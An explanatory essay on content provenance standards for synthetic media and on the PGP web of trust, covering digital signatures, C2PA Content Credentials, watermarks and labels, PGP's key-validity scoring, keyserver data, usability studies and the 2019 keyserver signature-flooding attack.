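# Content provenance and labelling standards for synthetic media, and why the web of trust did not take hold

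## What a digital signature can and cannot say about a picture or a text

Content provenance is the history of a digital file: what device or program made it, who signed it and what people changed. Interest in it has grown because synthetic media (images, sound, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered) can now pass for genuine. The best-known standard for recording provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The coalition calls its signed records Content Credentials. Companies also hide watermarks in AI output and put visible labels on it, and the European Union, China and other jurisdictions have begun to require such measures.

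Content Credentials depend on organisations that confirm identities. An older scheme, the web of trust, was designed to work without them. In the early 1990s, the encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) let users certify one another's cryptographic keys and decide for themselves whose certifications to accept. The scheme never spread far beyond specialists. Both systems use the same mathematical tool, the digital signature, and have to make up for the same gap in it.

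### The flood photograph

Suppose a river floods a city and a freelance photographer takes a picture of one street under water. A photo agency buys the picture and crops it. A newspaper publishes the cropped version with a caption, and strangers repost it, some with new captions. Someone who was never there uses an image generator to make a picture of the same street with the water a metre higher, and that picture circulates too. A reader who sees both cannot reliably tell by eye which came from a camera.

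### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. The photographer's file may be many megabytes, but its hash is still 64 characters long, and changing a single pixel produces an entirely different one.

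A hash alone is weak protection. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) points out that anyone who alters the picture can compute a new hash and replace the old one. The remedy is to combine the hash with a secret. The photographer generates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. She uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key, but nobody can use that key to make a new signature.

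RSA, the oldest of the three methods in the NIST standard, shows how this is possible. The public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key a pair (n, d). To sign a hash h, the photographer computes

s = h^d mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. To check the signature s, someone else computes s^e mod n and compares the result with the hash of the file in hand. Take toy values: n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, and a picture whose hash happens to be 4. The signature is 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. The checker computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 4, hashes the picture, gets 4 again, and accepts. Had somebody altered the picture so that its hash came to 5, the two numbers would disagree.

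With numbers this small, a forger can quickly factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private 7. Real keys use an n of at least 2,048 bits, or over 600 decimal digits, which ordinary computers cannot practically factor. Real schemes also pad the hash before the calculation. NIST does not expect any of its three methods to withstand a large quantum computer, and anyone who steals the private key can forge signatures whatever the size of n.

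A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation, product or device. The signer is usually a certificate authority, which asks the applicant for proof of identity and then signs the name and the key together. Checking the certificate requires a second public key, the authority's.

A digital signature covers the exact file that was signed, so any edit, even a harmless one, makes the check fail. If an agency crops a photographer's signed picture, the check fails just as it would if someone had painted a shark into the water. To preserve the history, the agency has to sign its own version and include a statement about the version it started from. A Content Credential is essentially a standard format for a chain of such statements.

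Replacing a Latin "a" in the newspaper's article with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter changes the hash, although readers see no difference. A PDF or word-processor file can contain a signature, but a paragraph copied from it into a chat loses the signature because plain text has no place to store one.

### Unchanged, traceable, vouched for, true

Someone who asks whether the flood picture is real may want to know whether the file is unchanged, where it came from, who vouches for it, or whether it is true. A signature directly answers only the first question, which is about the file's integrity. A valid signature is very strong evidence that the parts of the file that the signer hashed have not changed.

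A digital signature can protect a statement about a picture's provenance, or where it came from, but it does not test whether the statement is true. A camera can write the time, the place and its own model name into the file as metadata (data describing the content) and sign them together with the image. A successful check then shows that nobody has altered the statement since, but not that the camera's clock was right. NIST compares the signature's role to that of a notary, because it records that the signer attested to the metadata, and any further confidence has to come from what people know about the signer's habits. NIST's report on synthetic content gives the example of a camera that signs an image after AI software inside the camera has already modified it. C2PA's white paper, C2PA (2025), describes a check on whether the provenance data are well-formed, untampered and from a signer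 on a recognised list, and disclaims any judgement on whether they are "true".

A valid signature does not by itself show who owns the key that made it, and both Content Credentials and the web of trust have to fill that gap. Whoever made the synthetic flood picture can generate a key pair in under a second, attach the newspaper's name to it and sign the picture. The signature will verify, because the public key matches the private key and the hash matches the file. NIST's signature standard gives the example that anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim it came from the US President. The person checking therefore needs independent assurance of who owns the key. A self-signed certificate does not provide this, because an impostor can make one too. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a digital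 signature as enabling verification of both the provider's authenticity and the content's integrity, which is accurate only once somebody has connected the key to the provider.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) separates provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which concerns whether the content truthfully represents events in the world. Good answers to the other questions leave open whether a picture is truthful. A stranger can repost the genuine photograph, unaltered and with the newspaper's signature intact, and claim that it shows a different city. NIST worries that a picture that passes every technical check may be believed more than it should be when someone takes it out of context. The street in the synthetic picture really did flood, so someone taken in by it ends up with a true belief about the flood but false beliefs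 about the depth of the water and where the picture came from.

Public discussion is confused partly because different documents use the word "authentic" to mean different things. NIST's "content authentication" means using provenance data to establish that material is authentic rather than synthetic. This does not establish that the material is truthful, so a staged photograph could pass.

Although a signature proves little, the best reason to use one is that it makes the signer accountable. A signature from a known key is evidence that a third party can examine, and the signer cannot easily disown it later. If a newspaper signs a picture together with a caption naming the wrong street, readers can hold the newspaper to that caption wherever the signed file turns up. The signature does not make the caption correct, but it gives the newspaper a reason to be careful and stops others from passing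 off their own words as the newspaper's. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that confidence in the content depends on how far the audience trusts the signer. Accountability and trust both require the audience to know who the signer is.

### Three ways to connect a key to its holder

Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, and Jon Callas, who later worked on it, distinguish three ways to decide whether a key belongs to the person it names: direct, hierarchical and cumulative trust.

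Direct trust means getting the key from its holder. The photographer visits the agency and hands over her public key, or reads out its hash over the telephone to an editor who recognises her voice. NIST's signature standard allows this if the users judge it secure enough for their purposes. The method involves no third party who could make a mistake, and it works very well for a handful of regular correspondents. It is impractical for large groups, because 100 picture editors who each had to check the keys of 1,000 freelancers would need 100,000 separate encounters.

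Hierarchical trust puts a certificate authority in the middle. Each of the 1,000 freelancers proves her identity to the authority once, and each of the 100 editors accepts the authority's key once, so 1,100 steps replace 100,000. Browsers already check websites' identities this way, and C2PA adopted the same kind of certificate. The newspaper's readers barely notice the procedure. Their software comes with a list of acceptable authorities, uses an authority's key to check the newspaper's certificate, and then uses the newspaper's key to check the picture. Whoever compiled the list has decided for the readers which authorities to trust. The drawbacks are that trust is concentrated in the authorities and that their quality varies. According to NIST's synthetic-content report, authorities differ in the proof of identity they require, and attackers have occasionally broken into one, which lets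 them issue valid certificates in false names.

Cumulative trust, or the web of trust, builds confidence from several pieces of evidence, none of which need be enough alone. A newspaper editor who has never met a photographer may decide that signatures from two colleagues, whose keys she has already checked, are enough for her to accept the photographer's key. People whose signatures count as evidence are called introducers, and PGP adds up their signatures by a fixed scoring rule. Nobody needs an authority's permission to join, and the editor remains free to disbelieve anyone, but she cannot judge a key if all its introducers are strangers to her. Hal Finney, an early PGP developer, thought users often missed this. His *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions* explains that the signatures on a key are useful only if the person checking it knows one of the signers, personally or by reputation, although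 the phrase "web of trust" suggests that any path of signatures between two people will do. Most of the newspaper's readers know nobody who knows the photographer, so the signatures don't help them.

The three overlap because each depends on something like direct trust. The reader has to get an authority's own key somehow, normally inside the software, and the editor in the web of trust had to check her two colleagues' keys before she could rely on their signatures. All three establish only the name of a key's owner, so an authority or a dozen conscientious introducers can correctly certify a key that belongs to a liar.

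### Signed metadata, watermarks, fingerprints and labels

Signed metadata are statements about a file's origin and history, protected by a digital signature and normally stored in the file itself. Content Credentials are one example. They can include a detailed history, but anyone can delete them.

A watermark is a signal embedded in the pixels, sound samples or word choices of the content itself. It is usually too faint for people to notice, but software can detect it. Because it is part of the content, it can survive changes that remove metadata. It may only identify the generator that made the content, or it may carry an identification number that links to a fuller record elsewhere.

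A fingerprint is a value computed from how content looks or sounds. A cropped or recompressed copy should have a similar fingerprint, whereas the hash used in a signature would change completely. The agency computes the fingerprint of the original, stores it in a database without attaching anything to the picture, and later searches for near-copies. Different pictures can match by accident, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches.

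A label is a notice that people see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" beneath the synthetic flood picture. Lawyers distinguish labels from marking, which is machine-readable information that the content is AI-generated. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) classes watermarks and signed metadata as marking and the visible notice as labelling. The European Commission's code states that the purpose of a label is to inform people about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

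### Certifying the genuine and marking the synthetic

These tools serve two purposes that people often confuse: certifying genuine material and marking synthetic material. Photographers, agencies and newspapers can sign a real picture so that readers can recognise it as genuine, while an image generator can mark its output so that readers, or the platforms they use, can recognise it as synthetic. Content Credentials began closer to the first purpose. According to Young and colleagues, a Microsoft research team prototyped a way to show that news from a trusted source had reached the consumer without being tampered with, and people later also used the standard to disclose AI-generated content.

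Signatures are more useful for certifying genuine pictures than for marking synthetic ones. To defeat a scheme that certifies genuine pictures, a deceiver has to forge a credential, which signatures are good at preventing. To defeat a scheme that marks synthetic pictures, the deceiver only has to remove the mark, which a signature does not prevent, or use a generator that never adds one. In their comparison of the methods, Young and colleagues rate signed provenance as resistant to forgery but not to removal by platforms, and watermarks as resistant to removal by platforms but not to forgery. They do not credit either with resisting a deliberate attempt at removal.

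A missing signal means little under either scheme. An unmarked flood picture may come from a camera or from a generator that does not mark its output. An uncertified one may be a fake, the work of a freelancer whose camera cannot sign, or a signed original that lost its record when it was reposted. Readers may overlook this once credentials become common, and Young and colleagues warn that people could come to discredit legitimate photographs merely because they lack provenance. Editing also makes the two schemes harder to keep separate. If the photographer uses an AI tool to remove a raindrop from the lens, her picture falls partly under both, and Young and colleagues expect such mixtures to make up most media.

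## How the PGP web of trust decides whether a key is genuine

Phil Zimmermann released PGP in 1991 so that ordinary people could encrypt their email, and in the manual for version 2.0, a year later, he set out a plan for connecting keys to people. Users needed a way to check whose key they had, because someone who encrypts a letter with an eavesdropper's public key, thinking it is Bob's, lets the eavesdropper read it. Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM), an internet standard of the same period, relied on a hierarchy of certificate authorities. Zimmermann objected that such authorities would dictate whom people must trust. He wanted users to pick their own introducers, collect signatures on their own keys and pass these on whenever they gave out a key. He expected that anyone who received a key would trust at least one or two of its signers, and that a "decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence"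 would grow out of these choices.

The PGP web of trust allows certificate authorities. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, by Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, describes one as a special kind of user. An authority can sign as many keys as it likes, but each person decides how much to trust its signatures.

### Key validity and trust in an introducer

PGP distinguishes the validity of Alice's key, meaning whether the key is really hers, from her reliability as an introducer, meaning whether she checks carefully before she signs someone else's key.

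For a signature on a key to count, the signer's own key must be valid and the user must trust the signer as an introducer. If an editor's brother hands her his public key in person, she knows that it is his, but she may also know that he would sign anything a friend gave him. She should then treat his key as valid and disregard his signatures on other keys. She may also trust a colleague to check keys carefully but never have obtained the colleague's key. Signatures in the colleague's name are then useless to her, since an impostor could have made them.

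The word "trust" causes much of the confusion here. GnuPG (GNU Privacy Guard) is a free program that follows the same standard as PGP. On its mailing list, a contributor who signs as David explained that signing a key makes it valid, while setting trust on it means being willing to rely on the signatures its owner makes. A signature travels with the key, where anyone can read it, but the rating of an introducer stays on the user's own computer. An editor can therefore rate a friend as careless without the friend finding out. Because ratings are private, newcomers start with none and have to enter each one themselves.

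The GnuPG wiki illustrates the procedure with Alice and Bob. Alice meets Bob, signs his key and uploads the signature. A friend of Alice's then downloads Bob's key, which now has Alice's signature, but GnuPG does not accept it yet. The friend first has to open Alice's key in the program and choose how far to trust her to verify other people's keys: unknown, not at all, marginally, fully or ultimately. People normally reserve "ultimately" for their own keys.

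### The scoring rule

PGP turns these ratings into a decision by adding up points. A signature from a partly trusted introducer counts one point, a signature from a fully trusted introducer counts two, and two points make a key valid. If p partly trusted and f fully trusted introducers have signed the key, the test is

p + 2f ≥ 2.

Signatures from anyone else count zero, however many there are. A key that the user has checked and signed in person needs no points.

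Suppose Nora is a picture editor at the photo agency. She has checked the keys of three colleagues in person. She trusts Omar fully, because she has seen him refuse to sign a key for someone without a passport, and she trusts Priya and Luis partly. Three freelancers now send her signed pictures.

Ana's key has signatures from Priya and Luis, worth one point each, so PGP accepts it. Ben's key has only Priya's signature, so it has one point and fails, although a signature from Omar alone would have been enough. Chloe's key has three signatures but scores zero because Nora has never heard of the signers. They may have inspected Chloe's passport carefully, but Nora's program can't take that into account.

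Accepting Ana's key does not make Ana an introducer. If Ana has signed Ben's key, her signature adds nothing to Ben's score until Nora decides how far to trust Ana's judgement.

The rule that causes Chloe's failure also protects Nora. Ulrich and colleagues consider an attacker, Mallory, who invents many people and uses their keys to sign a false key in Bob's name. These signatures don't count unless the victim has rated the signers by hand, which people are unlikely to do for strangers. Jägenstedt (2013), in *How to find and verify a trust path?*, asked whether one could instead give partial trust to every key in the world and require several signatures. Daniel Kahn Gillmor replied that this was unsafe because one person can hold many keys.

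GnuPG applies a stricter version of the rule. By default, a key needs a signature from one fully trusted introducer or from three marginally trusted ones, according to GnuPG's *How to change the configuration*. Ana's key, which passed in PGP, therefore fails in GnuPG. Users can change both thresholds. GnuPG also limits a chain of signatures to five steps. Nora's signature on Omar's key is one step and Omar's signature on a freelancer's key is another, so there can be at most four introducers between Nora and a stranger, and she must have rated each of them.

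Adding up points makes sense only if introducers make their mistakes independently. Suppose that one impostor in ten could fool Priya, and one in ten could fool Luis. If their errors are unrelated, an impostor fools both of them about once in a hundred times, so requiring two signatures makes the check much more reliable. The argument for calling the web fault-tolerant is strongest in this situation. If Priya and Luis instead looked at the same forged driving licence together, Luis's signature adds almost nothing to Priya's, but PGP still counts two points, just as it does when their errors are unrelated.

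### Key-signing parties and keyservers

Nobody knows exactly how the web of signatures grew, but according to Ulrich and colleagues it is commonly agreed that personal contact, especially at key-signing parties, played a major part. At these parties, often held at technical conferences, PGP users check one another's identities. Each participant brings the hash of her public key on paper. (PGP users call this hash a fingerprint, but it is unrelated to the fingerprints that find near-copies of pictures.) She shows her passport and confirms the hash, and the others note that the hash belongs to the person named in the passport. At home they download her key, check that its full hash matches their notes, and sign it. Careful participants also exchange messages with the email address on the key to confirm that it is hers. If 30 people attend and everyone signs everyone else's key, the party produces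 30 × 29 = 870 signatures.

It is hard to tell from those signatures how thoroughly each signer checked the key. GnuPG lets signers record this. Level 3 means an extensive check, for example of the key's hash, a passport and the email address, level 2 means a casual check, and level 1 means no check at all. But by default the program does not prompt for a level and records level 0, which makes no claim about checking. When GnuPG calculates validity, it discards level 1 signatures but accepts level 0 signatures, so a signature made without any check still counts if the signer leaves the default in place.

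Keyservers are public directories where people upload keys and the signatures on them. Most servers copy entries from one another, so a user needs to send a key to only one. Anyone can upload a key under any name, so finding a key there is no evidence of who owns it. The servers that Ulrich and colleagues studied never delete anything, which makes it very hard for an attacker to remove a key. The owner cannot remove it either, and can only publish a revocation, a notice that the key should no longer be used. Looking up a key also reduces privacy, because the server's operator sees who asked for which key and when. For this reason, GnuPG does not automatically fetch an unknown signer's key by default.

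Keyservers are no longer a dependable source of the signatures that the web of trust needs. After attackers flooded keys with bogus signatures in 2019, GnuPG's developers added a safeguard. By default, the program now imports from most keyservers only the signatures that owners make on their own keys. According to the option's description in openSUSE's *gnupg-CVE-2019-13050_1_of_5.patch*, a Linux distributor's copy of the change, this also excludes valid signatures from other people, which the web of trust requires. The web of trust is still GnuPG's default model for new users, but a new user who fetches Ana's key from such a server gets it without Priya's and Luis's signatures, and has to change the setting or obtain them some other way.

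### Why a path of signatures is not enough

In a message of 30 March 1994, Hal Finney argued that PGP does not treat a key as genuine just because a path of signatures connects two strangers. If it did, the web of trust would be very powerful, because social research suggests that only about half a dozen steps of acquaintance separate any two people. Finney reposted the argument (Hal, 1995) in *the problem that destroyed PGP*, a discussion on the cypherpunks mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, after another subscriber wrote that the web of trust was not proving effective on the scale of the internet.

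Finney imagines that he wants to write to Joe, and that four people, A, B, C and D, connect the two of them. Finney has signed the key of A, and each of the four has signed the key of the next person in line, so the chain ends with D's signature on Joe's key. This chain has five steps, so it would just fit within GnuPG's limit. But Finney can't use it unless he knows D, because Joe's key depends on D's signature and Finney otherwise has no idea whether D checks anything before signing.

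PGP does follow chains, which is probably why people misread it. If Finney knows and trusts A, B, C and D, the program can use A's signature to verify B's key, B's signature to verify C's, and so on to Joe's. The chain saves him from collecting D's key in person, but he must already know whether D is careful about signing keys. He concludes that people can communicate securely only with those they know and those their acquaintances know, a maximum of two hops.

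The GnuPG wiki similarly concludes that users will probably name only people they know as introducers, which gives them "a single level of indirection". Most people do not want to maintain such ratings, and without them GnuPG accepts only the keys that they have signed themselves. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* advises beginners to start with themselves and one or two others, sign each other's keys, and expect that they may have trouble validating anybody else's.

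Finney's limit is a little looser than it sounds, because he counts introducers whom the user knows only by reputation, so a famous and careful signer could serve thousands of strangers. He also saw that a longer chain would require a second kind of signature, in which the signer vouches for both the key owner's identity and their care as an introducer. If C had vouched for D in this way, someone who relied on C's judgement would have a reason to rely on D's signature on Joe's key.

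PGP later acquired such a feature, the trust signature, and GnuPG's default model includes it. The signer states how much to trust the key's owner as an introducer and how many further steps that trust may extend, and can restrict it to one internet domain. This suits a company, where staff can let one colleague vouch for everyone else's keys. It helps less among strangers. As Finney argued at the outset, people will sign a stranger's key after a glance at a driving licence, but they can honestly vouch for only a few close friends as careful signers. Trust signatures would therefore be much scarcer than ordinary ones, and each further link depends on a judgement that the user cannot check.

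### The flood photograph

Suppose Ana took the flood photograph, and Tom, a reader in another country, has her original file, her signature and her public key. His software can verify that the key signed the file. Sequoia PGP's *Web of Trust* explains that this check needs no outside information, but that no calculation can derive the right key from an email address alone. Tom therefore needs introducers to establish which key is Ana's.

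Ana's key may have 40 signatures from colleagues, editors and people she met at conferences, but Tom knows none of them, so the key scores zero. GnuPG reports a good signature and tags it "[uncertain]", meaning there is no evidence that the key belongs to the person named. If the maker of the synthetic picture generates a key in Ana's name, signs it with 40 invented keys and signs the picture, Tom sees the same result. The web of trust gives him no reason to prefer the genuine photograph. Nora, at the agency, can check Ana's key with PGP and have it accepted. Her result and Tom's are both correct because validity depends on whom the person checking knows.

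Tom could instead use GnuPG's experimental "trust on first use" mode, which stores the first key it receives for an email address and warns him if a different one turns up later. If he has followed Ana's work for years, he can at least tell that the flood picture comes from the same source as the earlier ones. GnuPG's manual describes this as significantly weaker than the web of trust, because it shows only that the key has not changed. It doesn't help if Tom first comes across a photographer on the day of the flood.

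Tom's other option is to find an introducer he knows by reputation. If the newspaper prints the hash of its key in every edition, Tom can check that key, rate the newspaper as fully trusted and accept Ana's key on the newspaper's signature alone. That one decision would cover every photographer whose key the newspaper has signed, but the newspaper would in effect be Tom's certificate authority. Finney expected this. He pointed to SLED, a service then starting up, which would sign a person's key on the evidence of a signed cheque with that person's name on it. He wrote that people might end up choosing between an unsigned key and one signed by "some faceless bureaucracy", which he thought no better than PEM.

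## Why the PGP web of trust stayed small

Finney's two-hop limit explains why the web of trust was of little use to a stranger like Tom, but not why so few PGP users joined it, when joining took little more than swapping signatures with a member. Critics have blamed the sparse connections between users, the difficult software and the keyservers. They also say that signing keys was awkward, public and unrewarded. Defenders reply that the web worked for the groups that needed it, and that hardly anyone wanted encrypted email.

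This disagreement is partly about why so few people used PGP and partly about why so few PGP users joined the web of trust. An explanation for one may not apply to the other.

### What the keyservers held in 2009

Ulrich and colleagues analysed a copy of the whole keyserver database from December 2009, which contained 2,725,504 keys. Only 325,410, about 12%, were valid keys that had given or received at least one valid signature. Excluding expired, revoked and damaged keys raises the share only to about 15%. No chain of signatures led to the remaining keys, so nobody could check them through introducers.

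Most of the 325,410 keys could not reach one another either. A signature works in only one direction. Nora's signature on Ana's key helps people who rely on Nora to check Ana, but it does not help Ana's friends to check Nora. Two people can check each other only if chains of signatures run both ways. Ulrich and colleagues sorted the keys into groups in which every member had a chain to every other member. They found 240,283 groups, most of them a single key. The largest had 44,952 members, or 14% of the web and less than 2% of the database. Its members could also reach about 92,000 keys outside the group, but the owners of those keys had no chain back.

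The pattern was already visible in 1995. In the discussion where Hal Finney reposted his argument that year, a subscriber named W. Kinney described looking through the latest collection of keys from MIT. Most had no signatures except their owners' own, and most of the rest were signed by people with no connection to Kinney. Kinney saw "disconnected 'islands' of signatures" rather than a web.

### Reach and reliability

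Inside the largest group, the average distance from one key to another was 6.07 steps, while GnuPG follows chains of at most five. Keys on the fringe raise this average, and many pairs were closer. Even so, the best-placed key could reach only 40,100 others within five steps, and three quarters of the keys could reach no more than about 30,500. These counts are upper bounds. The database contains signatures but not users' private ratings of introducers, so the counts assume that everyone had rated every introducer along the way.

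A longer chain reaches more people but is less reliable. Suppose each introducer is right nine times in ten about the key they sign. A chain of five steps relies on four introducers, because the user has checked the first key in person, and the chance that all four are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9^4 ≈ 0.66.

The table sets this calculation beside the reach that Ulrich and colleagues measured.

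| Steps to the key | Introducers | Chance that all are right | Keys within reach for three quarters of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 81% | at most 3,300 |
| 4 | 3 | 73% | at most 16,300 |
| 5 | 4 | 66% | at most 30,500 |
| 6 | 5 | 59% | beyond GnuPG's limit |

The nine-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and multiplying the chances assumes that the introducers make their mistakes independently. If the same forged passport would fool all four, the chain is as reliable as a single introducer, at 90%. If their mistakes never coincide, the figure falls to 60%. A broken chain leaves the user with no good evidence either way. The key at the end may still be genuine, since most people who ask for a signature are not impostors.

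A second chain through different people would help a great deal. If two four-introducer chains lead to the same key and their errors are unrelated, both fail only about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34). But many users had no second chain. Keys in the largest group averaged about nine signatures, but the vast majority had only one or two because a minority of enthusiasts had collected most of the signatures. Two signatures are too few for GnuPG to accept a key based on partly trusted introducers alone. To check such a key, a user had to fully trust one particular introducer, and the same was often true of keys further back along the chain.

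The group as a whole did not depend on a few keys, however. When Ulrich and colleagues removed its 240 best-connected keys from their model, about 40,000 members could still all reach one another. Removing the three certificate authorities that had signed keys in the group left 42,455 members connected in this way. Halpin (2020) argues in *SoK*, a review of attempts to repair PGP, that the web's small-world structure leads to essentially the same kind of trust as a centralised system. The removal experiment counts against this, at least for those three authorities.

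Sparse connections alone are also a weak explanation, because saying that few people signed each other's keys nearly restates what needs explaining. But they can explain why the web did not recover, since a newcomer who finds, as Kinney did, that almost every signature comes from a stranger has little reason to collect more.

### Twelve campaign workers and ten pairs of friends

The usability experiments mainly help explain why so few people used PGP. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested PGP 5.0 on twelve people who were experienced with email but could not describe the difference between public-key and private-key cryptography. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. The researchers supplied the manuals and answered email as the colleagues.

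Four of the twelve participants succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one seemed to think the program had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it, and only two of the seven corrected the error in time. Another participant generated a key pair for each colleague and never discovered the mistake.

The web of trust played little part in the study. The researchers had signed all five colleagues' keys with the campaign manager's key, which gave participants a simple way to judge the keys. Of the eight people who fetched them, three expressed some concern about whether to trust them. One of the three noticed the manager's signatures and was reassured, but none used PGP's validity and trust ratings. Whitten and Tygar had not included signing other people's keys, or judging keys by their signatures,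 among the minimum skills they set out to evaluate. They recommended hiding the ratings from beginners, who they thought wanted protection from eavesdroppers and would be inclined to trust every key they acquired.

Sheng and colleagues revisited PGP's usability with version 9 in *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (2006). They found that key management was still hard, and that encryption had become so unobtrusive that people were unsure whether it had happened. They also reported a rival interpretation from Garfinkel, who attributed the trouble participants had in the original study to the way PGP certifies keys. If he is right, difficulty of use and the trust model are the same explanation for why the web of trust stayed small.

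The most useful test of Garfinkel's view came later, in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (2015). Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues gave ten pairs of students who were already friends Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. One friend had to send the other tax details in encrypted form and receive an encrypted code in reply. Only one pair finished, after the full 45 minutes, and it was the only pair in which someone had previously learned about public-key cryptography. In seven pairs, including the successful one, someone encrypted a message with their own public key. One participant emailed a friend his private key and its password.

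These pairs did not need introducers, because they knew each other and were free to communicate by any other means. They could have confirmed each other's keys in a minute by telephone, yet nine pairs still failed. Garfinkel's view still has some merit, because software that fetched and checked keys automatically would have prevented most of these errors. But the students failed because they had to handle keys at all, and they would have had the same problem under any trust model that required them to do so.

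Both samples were small, and Ruoti and colleagues' participants were all students. The experiments show that beginners fail at PGP without help, but not how many people outside the studies gave up on it for that reason. They are also little evidence about the owners of the 2.7 million keys on the servers, who had at least managed to make and publish a key.

### What signing costs the signer

Most of those owners never joined the web. Some of their keys were probably tests, since Whitten and Tygar noted that a beginner trying out the program could permanently leave several test keys on a server. But test keys seem unlikely to account for five keys in every six.

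A more likely reason is that the signer does the work while other people get the benefit. If Nora checks Ana's passport and signs her key, everyone who relies on Nora can verify Ana more easily. Nora gains nothing from publishing the signature, because she is already satisfied that the key is Ana's.

The 2009 data fit this account fairly well. Only about half the signatures in the largest group were reciprocated, although two people who have met and compared passports can sign each other's keys with little extra effort. The German publisher Heise ran a certificate authority whose own key was in that group, but only 2,578 of the 23,813 keys it had signed were also in the group. The owners of the other 21,000 or so keys had made the effort to get a signature that made their keys easier to verify, but had not signed any key in the group, which is all they needed to do to join. Some of them may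 have had no use for the web beyond Heise's signature, or may not have known that signing in return would help.

People who ran projects on PGP saw the same problem. In *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org*, a mailing-list discussion from June 2019, one contributor considered asking developers to import, approve and upload the signatures on their own keys, but expected coverage to fall because "people simply won't care". The contributor pointed out that this would hurt the users who needed to verify those keys. Gerck (2000) had already complained, in *reflecting on PGP, keyservers, and the Web of Trust*, that users add, change and delete entries haphazardly, that nobody guarantees a chain is up to date, and that nobody is responsible when it fails. Gerck thought these problems made PGP difficult to use in business but were unimportant among close friends or clients.

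Signing also creates social pressure, because anyone can read the signatures on a keyserver. *The Leaf of Trust* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) describes signatures as public, one-way relationships. If Alice signs Bob's key and Bob doesn't sign hers, everyone can see that, including Alice. A careful signer has to be willing to refuse a friend who turns up without a passport, and a less careful one may find it easier to sign anyway or to avoid key signing altogether.

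Halpin points out a privacy problem: the keyservers disclose each user's network of contacts to anyone who looks. Ulrich and colleagues showed how much an outsider could learn from this. They divided the largest group into communities using only who had signed whose key, then compared these with the email domains on the keys. About half of the communities drew at least 80% of their members from a single top-level domain, such as a country's. By one of their methods, about 40% of the communities had signatures made within 30 days of each other, as one would expect after a key-signing party. For a journalist with confidential sources, a public record of who met whom and when is a good reason not to take part. None of these authors measured how many people it deterred.

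### The keyserver flood of 2019

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers attached junk signatures to the keys of two well-known PGP developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. Hansen (2019) reported just under 150,000 signatures on his key. Gillmor, writing as dkg in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, counted about 55,000 on his. An earlier attack on another developer had involved about 5,000. The signatures did not have to fool anybody to do damage, because GnuPG slowed to a standstill when processing a key that carried so many. On Gillmor's computer, checking one of his signatures on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time, when it would normally take much less than one.

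The attack succeeded because of decisions that had seemed sensible in the early 1990s. According to Hansen, PGP's supporters feared that governments would force keyserver operators to replace or remove keys, so they agreed that servers would only add information, never delete it. The servers regularly compared their contents, so that if a government tampered with one, the others would restore what was missing. The servers also let anyone add a signature to anyone's key. Once the junk signatures were in the network, neither the victims nor the operators could remove them.

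The servers were also nearly impossible to repair. The standard server software had begun as a demonstration for a doctoral thesis, written in a little-used programming language, and Hansen knew of nobody who felt qualified to overhaul it. Even if someone had overhauled it, no central authority could have made the operators install the new version. Developers had known about the weakness for more than a decade.

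Ulrich and colleagues had judged the web very robust, partly because the keyservers never deleted keys, so an attacker could hardly remove one. They were right about deletion, but in 2019 attackers exploited the same property by adding signatures to keys, which the servers would not delete either.

GnuPG's developers responded within two weeks. Koch (2019), in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*, announced on 9 July that the program would by default ignore other people's signatures on keys from keyservers. Hansen and Gillmor both advised people to switch to a new keyserver that a group of PGP developers had opened earlier in June. It confirmed email addresses before listing them. Even before the flood, it had left out other people's signatures, chiefly because spammers could use them to attach arbitrary data to anyone's key. zerokspot's blog post *Signed GPG keys and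 keyservers* (2019) describes how the blogger signed a key and uploaded it, but everyone who downloaded it again found the new signature missing.

Breitmoser, who ran the new server, suggested in *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org* (2019) that signatures could return if the server published only those approved by the owner of the signed key. The server later adopted a rule of this kind. The rule stops strangers from flooding a key with signatures, but it gives owners one more task, and they had not been eager to do the earlier ones.

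The flood explains at most why the web of trust became harder to use after 2019, not why it was small in 1995 or 2009. The design that allowed the flood may have discouraged people who disliked permanent public records even before then, but nobody has shown how much this mattered.

### Close communities and the demand for encrypted email

Some of PGP's supporters deny that the web of trust failed. In the same mailing-list discussion, Teemu Likonen thought that it generally works only in tight communities whose members can verify each other's keys, and that such communities can distribute keys through their own websites (quoted in Ryabitsev 2019). On this view, the new keyserver's policy did little harm. Konstantin Ryabitsev, of the Linux Foundation, replied that distributing keys this way was harder than it seemed and called the loss of signatures "kind of a deal-breaker".

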